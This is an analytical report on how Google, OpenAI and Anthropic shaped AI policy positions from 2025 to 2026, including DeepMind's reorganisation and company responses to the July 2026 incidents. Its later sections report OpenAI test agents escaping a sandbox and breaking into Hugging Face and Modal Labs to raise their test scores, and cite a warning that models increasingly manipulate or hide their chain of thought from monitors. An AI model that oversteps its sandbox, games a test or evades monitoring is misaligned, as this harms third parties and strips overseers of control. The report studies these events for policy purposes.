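| Testing for severe risks | Voluntary | Government capacity first, then compulsory if the evidence warrants it | Standards and protocols developed with industry |
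| Biden-era limits on chip exports | Admit more countries to the top tier | Tighten them for the second tier | A disproportionate burden on American cloud companies |

Google did discuss severe risks, as a subject for national security agencies. It proposed research with national laboratories on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and protocols for finding dangerous capabilities in frontier models. According to Just Security, a national security law website that summarised about ten of the responses, Google opposed compulsory disclosures that might reveal trade secrets or details of a model's design, arguing that these could help attackers. Google also argued that a developer shouldn't be liable for everything its customers do with a model.

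These are familiar positions for a company with Google's range of businesses. The response has three paragraphs on copyright, privacy and patents, including a complaint about how the patent office handles challenges to bad patents. It reads like the work of a department that has dealt with regulators for twenty years and now also covers AI.

### What DeepMind's leaders were saying

Hassabis and Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, both signed the 2023 extinction statement. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews but Google's own leaders do not. On April 2, 2025, less than three weeks after Google filed its response, Axios quoted Legg as saying that AI was a very powerful technology and "can and should be regulated". In a 2025 interview, Hassabis compared AI with nuclear energy and said it could be "terribly destructive".

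Neither man contradicted the filing outright. Google accepted that governments should regulate uses of AI in proportion to their risks, and Legg, at least in the part the institute quotes, didn't specify a law. But the emphasis differs widely. Google had just told the White House that policymakers worried too much, which would be hard to guess from Legg's remark.

The disagreement may be more concrete over who should examine the models. Hassabis said in 2025 that he was very worried about AI systems that deceive people, and encouraged government security institutes to investigate. Meyer reports that Google wanted an international norm under which only a company's home government would evaluate its models in depth. If "home" means the United States, Britain's AI Security Institute would have less access to models that DeepMind's researchers helped to build in London. Hassabis may have had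 no objection, and he isn't quoted on the proposal in the institute's record.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke very differently from the laboratory's leaders. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025 he said, "The biggest risk could be missing out." The filing is very close to his view and differs only from those of the laboratory's leaders, who run a division and don't set the position of the whole company.

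Divided authority therefore describes Google better than it does OpenAI or Anthropic. Altman and Amodei can overrule their policy teams. Hassabis could presumably argue with Walker, but Pichai was senior to both and publicly agreed with the filing's tone. Google divided this authority by design, however. It published its response, and Hassabis and Legg gave their interviews openly, so everyone concerned could see the difference. The original explanation, that nobody reconciled the texts because nobody had noticed the difference, doesn't work here.

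The arrangement suits Google. DeepMind's leaders can reassure recruits and the public that the people building the technology take its dangers seriously, while the parent company can ask for lighter rules in its own name. The arrangement can have this effect without anyone having planned it, as Nils Brunsson argued about organisations in general.

Neither Google's announcement nor the institute's records connect Hassabis or Legg with drafting, reviewing or approving the response. What part they, Larter or Lue played in it, if any, is unknown. DeepMind's staff may have supplied the passages on frontier models and national security, or the global affairs office may have written them from material the company had already published.

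### When outsiders treat Google and DeepMind as one

The Future of Life Institute's record on state AI laws says that "Google DeepMind" supported federal preemption "in its response" to the White House, but the document it cites is Google's. The entry on the EU's AI Act first describes DeepMind lobbying European officials in 2022 and 2023, then describes what Google argued in the next sentence.

The institute grades companies, so it has reason to treat a laboratory and its owner as one, and a parent's lobbying does benefit the laboratory. But combining them obscures which of the two took a position, and that matters for authorship. Another entry, for example, lists DeepMind as opposing SB 1047. The reporting establishes only that Google opposed the bill, and some of DeepMind's staff signed the employees' letter in favour of it.

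A submission DeepMind had made to a government in its own name, on a subject Google also addressed, would be a much better test. If it gave more weight to extreme risks than Google's did, Google's global affairs office would be the most likely source of the gap. If the two were similar, the gap would lie between DeepMind's leaders and its own policy team. A joint submission would be less informative because readers couldn't tell whose draft it followed.

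### Google moves its risk assessors into global affairs

In August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to a strategic role as chairman, and Google concentrated its AI leadership in California, The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, became its senior vice president, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). Hassabis, the best-known signatory of the extinction statement at Google, thus gave up day-to-day control of the laboratory.

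A change later that month bears directly on policy filings. Google planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs in September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Darth Sahara reported on a Russian technology site, in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), that the team assesses the risks of Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

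Some people inside the company feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds the worry that assessors who no longer belong to the laboratory may find it harder to see a model early, when its developers can still change it.

The move could help or hurt Google's policy filings. The people who draft them will share a department with the people who test Google's models for weapons risks, so drafters can ask colleagues how dangerous Gemini is. But the testers will report to the executives whose job is to persuade governments. A tester would have to report an alarming result to a department that might have to explain it to Congress. OpenAI's economists ended up in a similar position under Lehane.

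Anthropic had done nearly the reverse in March, when Clark left the policy team to run a group of research teams that includes the Frontier Red Team. Its risk testers now work under a founder who no longer runs lobbying, though he knows the policy staff well. It is too early to compare the results, but Google's change means that from September 2026 its global affairs office can't easily claim that it didn't know what the risk assessors had found.

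### The three companies compared

The table covers the March 2025 responses and later changes to policy heads and reporting lines. "Unknown" means that the answer isn't clear from the company's announcements or the press reports about them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of policy in March 2025 | Chris Lehane | Jack Clark | Kent Walker for the company; at DeepMind, unknown |
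| Later changes | Lehane became chief global affairs officer | Sarah Heck from March 2026; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar over all policy work, named August 2026 | Risk assessment team due to join global affairs in September 2026 |
| Reporting line | Lehane: probably to Jason Kwon, unconfirmed | Clark and Heck: unknown; Cuéllar: to Daniela Amodei | Walker: unknown; DeepMind's Tom Lue: unknown |
| Signatory of the March 2025 response | Lehane | None | Unknown; Walker presented it publicly |
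| Who approved it | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Documented technical involvement | No contributors named; OpenAI says it relies on "technical input" for its positions | Results of the company's own model tests; who reviewed the text is unknown | Unknown |

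## Research leaders and policy staff after the July 2026 security incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents reached the open internet and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on the test. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, and that Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days.

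By mid-September OpenAI's chief scientist, its head of global affairs and Anthropic's chief executive had all published essays asking for tighter control of AI development. OpenAI's position had started to change before the July break-ins, so the essays alone don't show that the break-ins pushed policy staff towards the researchers' view. Khan (2026) reports in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI endorsed compulsory audits in Illinois in May and published a proposal for federal rules on June 2. The proposal already included Lehane's "reverse federalism" plan for state laws.

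That proposal, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, said decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". It proposed institutions that could evaluate frontier AI and help policymakers judge whether the risks warranted "precautionary measures". The blueprint is a fairer baseline than the 2025 letters for judging what the incidents changed, because OpenAI published it only seven weeks before disclosing the break-ins.

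### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web, and the total later reached 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison.

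Research leaders signed this letter, though they had not signed the employees' letter on SB 1047 two years earlier. Fortune (2026) lists OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, Anthropic's former head of policy, also signed.

The signatories asked for the means to slow down if necessary, not for a slowdown or a particular law, which made it easier for the companies to agree. OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future". It hoped to contribute to work led by the US government on the necessary tools. Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, which served much the same purpose as OpenAI's statement.

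Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed his tone in the same weeks. Axios reported that he called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He then said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", to give society time to prepare. By the end of July, Altman, OpenAI's chief scientist and the company itself, in an official statement, had all accepted that AI development might have to slow down.

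### OpenAI asks California for a stricter law

On August 21, Lehane's global affairs team at OpenAI published a request on LinkedIn for California to make SB 53 stricter. The team wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. A year earlier, Lehane had asked Governor Newsom to accept federal or European frameworks in place of the state's requirements. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to SB 53.

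SB 53 already required large developers to report some incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The July break-in fell outside those rules. OpenAI proposed covering conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information", which is close to what its agents had just done.

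This definition was narrow. It would not have covered, for example, a model that deceived its own developer's testers or one that wrecked another company's system without exposing any secrets. In September Lehane described a somewhat broader rule, under which developers would have to notify victims if a model got past their security and accessed, altered or destroyed their protected systems or information.

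The request suggests that someone, probably safety or security staff, had told global affairs in some detail how the break-in happened. Neither Constantin nor Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, names anyone who worked on the request.

In his September essay, Lehane lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against the bill in 2025. Both can be true, since OpenAI may have come to support the law later, but Lehane's list omits the earlier opposition.

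### Pachocki's warning and Lehane's proposals

In *An Alien Mind*, published on September 6, Pachocki (2026) wrote that rapid progress in AI "calls for extreme caution". He strongly expected this progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive the development of their successors, and was "concerned no one is prepared for the consequences".

Pachocki bases his argument on how little researchers understand the models they build. Developers train a model by repeating a simple optimisation step using enormous amounts of computing power, and the result is too complex for them to describe fully. They can teach it to behave well in familiar situations but can't be sure how it will apply those lessons in new ones. In the Hugging Face incident, which Pachocki gave as an example, the agents kept to a limit on manipulating people but broke other limits, going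 against the spirit of what they had been taught elsewhere.

Three days later Lehane published his call for mandatory national safety requirements. He quoted Pachocki's "extreme caution" near the beginning and later cited the essay as one of the signs that policy had to move faster.

| | Pachocki, September 6 | Lehane, September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Self-improving AI; agents that pursue their own aims and may trick or blackmail people; cyberattacks; engineered pathogens; extreme concentration of power | Misaligned models; AI-accelerated AI research; cyberattacks; AI-enabled biological threats |
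| Slowing down | Companies should slow down voluntarily until shared safety limits exist | OpenAI will slow or stop work it can't make safe; companies and governments need shared rules on when to do so |
| Role of government | Make safety limits mandatory, with auditors, agencies or international bodies enforcing them; give international coordination top priority | Pass federal rules based on what models can do; let states act until Congress does; seek compatible international standards |
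| Limits on regulation | None proposed | Cover only the few best-resourced laboratories; avoid restricting open models by another route |

This was a large change from the voluntary arrangements in the three letters Lehane signed in 2025. He now defined misalignment as a model pursuing an objective "in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries", and wanted developers to be required to monitor for it.

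But Lehane left out the most uncomfortable parts of Pachocki's essay. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, to catch bad intentions. He warned that the company's ability to rely on this was "progressively diminishing", partly because models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at working without writing it out. Lehane mentioned the technique only as one of the safeguards OpenAI had introduced for its new model, Astra, so a legislator who read only Lehane would not learn of the chief scientist's warning.

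Their accounts of self-improvement differ in a similar way. Lehane wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was focusing its research on recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to remain at the frontier. The two statements can be reconciled, since Lehane was referring only to fully autonomous self-improvement and Pachocki wanted to keep people involved in the process, but Pachocki's makes the company's direction much clearer.

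Pachocki also wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". Lehane wrote that safeguards "must continue to stay ahead of capabilities", which implies that they were already ahead.

Lehane addressed his essay to the public as well as to governments, so it is not quite a policy filing, but it included formal endorsements of four California bills awaiting Newsom's decision. The bills covered organisations that assess AI risks, auditors' independence, children's use of chatbots, and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

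All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support came too late to affect their contents. It could still matter to the governor.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Amodei (2026) went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", and he feared that in six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

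Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and he wanted governments to require it of the company's competitors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

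Altman agreed publicly and said pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If so, OpenAI's leaders had been discussing the subject while Pachocki and Lehane prepared their essays. Altman also promised OpenAI would accept independent evaluators.

OpenAI's leaders differed somewhat in what they thought the public needed to hear. Shortly before Pachocki's essay appeared, Altman told Bloomberg TV that the industry hadn't done enough to explain AI's potential benefits, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges 'extreme caution' with pace of AI*. This doesn't contradict Pachocki, who also described great benefits.

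### Organised researchers and the Massachusetts audit bill

On October 2, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that a small group of leading researchers was "challenging executives, shaping policy and complicating negotiations with Washington". Employees told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with legislators in several states. Leading researchers have influence because they are scarce. The best can command pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to embrace regulation to keep them.

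OpenAI's spokesperson gave her a different explanation, saying that the company had a lot of internal debate but that "what ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology". The two accounts overlap because executives depend on researchers to tell them what the technology is doing. They differ over whether the company was following the evidence or trying to keep its staff.

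The shifts annoyed some officials. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. An administration that wants light regulation has its own reasons to blame researchers when a company asks for more of it.

There was agreement that AI companies should be audited, but how often and under whose authority remained unsettled. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require big developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, while the Illinois law requires annual audits. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with the other two companies about the Massachusetts proposal. Anthropic presumably favoured it,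 given how much outside scrutiny Amodei was asking for.

Lehane cited Massachusetts as evidence that OpenAI supports regulation, writing that the company had supported "independent audits in the frontier safety legislation" there. This is an endorsement of one idea in the legislation, and OpenAI could truthfully say it while opposing the four-month schedule or another part of the proposal. He also wrote that OpenAI preferred the federal government to require such assessments, because it could set consistent rules for assessors' qualifications and access to sensitive information. This is a reasonable concern, which OpenAI had also raised against SB 1047.

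The Massachusetts dispute shows that a broad call for mandatory rules can leave a lot unsettled. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had leaders who supported pacing, but they disagreed as companies over a bill that would have enabled outsiders to examine the companies.

### OpenAI dismisses three members of its safety staff

On October 1 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni, both researchers, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR, the research organisation that OpenAI asked to investigate the incident independently.

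OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It did not link the dismissals to the employees' communication with METR or to the incident, and did not disclose the specific reasons.

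The former employees answered in a four-page letter on October 8. They denied leaking to The Information concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra, or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors much less access. They also wrote that abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

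Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he said. Wang said the reason she was given was accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.

Forlini could not establish which account was right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't publish without exposing confidential information or the employees' private details. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI dismissed the employee who was its technical contact with an outside investigator within three weeks of Altman's promise to give such investigators more access.

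None of the three is known to have worked on a policy filing, so the dismissals don't show that OpenAI punished anyone for disagreeing with one. Their effect on filings is probably indirect. A safety researcher who finds that a draft letter to Congress exaggerates the company's ability to monitor its models now has some reason to hesitate before objecting, especially if objecting means sharing technical details with policy staff. The risk is greatest for junior staff, who lack the bargaining power of the elite researchers in Curi's article.

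### What the companies sought in October and November

In the autumn, OpenAI talked to lawmakers about both safety and its usual business concerns. On November 12 Bloomberg reported that the company had privately told lawmakers it supported tighter controls on China's access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China* notes that three weeks earlier, Politico had reported that OpenAI had grown quieter in its lobbying for strict limits. Anthropic had already publicly supported all three bills in question.

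OpenAI linked export controls to pacing in a new blueprint on "compute campuses", arguing that a secure American lead in chips would let US developers pace frontier AI responsibly and give governments more time to strengthen oversight. It also called for more AI infrastructure in the United States. OpenAI's policy work thus used the researchers' argument for slowing down partly as a reason to build more computing capacity at home and restrict it in China.

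This is less contradictory than it sounds, because Pachocki thought society would need powerful, well-aligned AI to protect itself against dangerous AI. But a lead gives developers time only if they use it to slow down, and export controls and new data centres don't require them to do that.

The midterm elections on November 3 gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Two days before the vote, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) previewed OpenAI's post-election plans and predicted that Washington would be harsher on AI companies.

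On November 4 Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, published the essay "2028: The AI Election". He asked for enforceable safety standards, independent assessments and ways to restrict or shut down dangerous systems, according to Jolyen's *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*. DCNews' *Nota secretă OpenAI către pretendenții la președinția SUA*, citing Politico, reported that he had also privately sent a memo on the 2028 election to about six possible presidential candidates and some members of Congress. The memo and the essay covered much the same subjects, and there is no sign in this case that he gave politicians a different agenda in private.

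That month Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside companies, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he treated these measures as a minimum and opposed any broad preemption of state laws. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. As with SB 1047 and the 2025 moratorium, its chief executive took a specific legislative position under his own name.

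### Whether the new position serves the companies

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposed changes to SB 53 could create a "moat" around established companies. Monitoring takes staff, technology and computing power, and OpenAI said its own improvements had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kimura argued that such costs would burden smaller developers most, but added that the protections might also be necessary.

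Regulation is less of a barrier to start-ups while SB 53 applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lehane also wanted federal rules limited to the handful of laboratories at the frontier. OpenAI's advantage would be over its larger rivals. It had already paid for stronger monitoring, so a law requiring the same of them would cost OpenAI little and stop them from saving money by going without it.

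Amodei was open about his commercial interest in coordination, writing that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers called Amodei's first essay a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, though Alberto chose to take Amodei at his word. A company would give up an advantage by promising to slow down alone, but it would keep whatever lead it had if it helped persuade all its rivals to slow down too.

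Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, pointed out that while Lehane promoted state laws, a super PAC funded by OpenAI's president was paying to preempt them. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to shape it in their favour.

California's "Adam's Law", named after a teenager who took his own life after consulting ChatGPT, is an example. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary negotiated with the bill's authors, and Newsom signed it in September. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part, and that Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law's requirements on the grounds that it doesn't allow users under 18. A company that opposes a bill outright usually can't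 get such an exemption.

Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, questioned OpenAI's support for stronger safety standards because the company had opposed SB 1047. Her doubt is fair, but self-interest doesn't make the new position insincere. OpenAI had also paused training and delayed its own research, which seems a lot to do just to improve its image. Commercial self-interest is most convincing as an explanation for why OpenAI favours rules that bind its competitors equally, but it doesn't explain why Pachocki published such a frank account of the company's weaknesses.

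### Why policy texts moved towards the researchers

OpenAI's leaders most likely changed the scientific and the political message together. Lehane quoted the chief scientist, Pachocki, and published three days after him, which could suggest that research leadership had persuaded global affairs. But OpenAI could hardly have settled its position on four state bills, a federal framework and international standards in three days, so Lehane's department must have done much of the work before Pachocki's essay appeared. Altman's remark about several weeks of discussions also supports this.

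Researchers could still have influenced that decision. Pachocki is one of the company's leaders and had signed the employees' letter in July. Once he had published his warning, global affairs would also have found it difficult to keep asking for voluntary arrangements. Kumari (2026) attributed the warning to the company in her headline, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, so any policy text that ignored it would have seemed to contradict OpenAI.

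The influence of rank-and-file staff is harder to measure. They say they helped persuade the company, and Greg Brockman's decision not to give the super PAC more money shows that their complaints could affect an executive. Their open dissent in 2024 had not changed the company's position on SB 1047, but by 2026 they had more allies and a real incident to cite.

The break-ins probably determined the timing and some of the content of OpenAI's proposals. Its August request closely followed the facts of the July incident, and the rule Lehane described in September was a broader version of that request. In June, OpenAI had left it to future institutions to judge whether precautions were needed, but by September it wanted shared standards on when development should slow or stop. The incidents can't explain why OpenAI supported audits in May, before they happened.

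Unlike ExxonMobil, OpenAI publicly admitted that it had reconsidered some of its positions, in Lehane's essay. That fits divided authority, but a company running two tracks would have had reason to do the same, because by September the old position was hurting it with employees, voters and legislators. Lehane didn't discuss whether OpenAI could still trust its models' chains of thought, but that omission was much less likely to cause trouble. Few legislators would ask about it, and Pachocki had answered the question in an essay on the same website.
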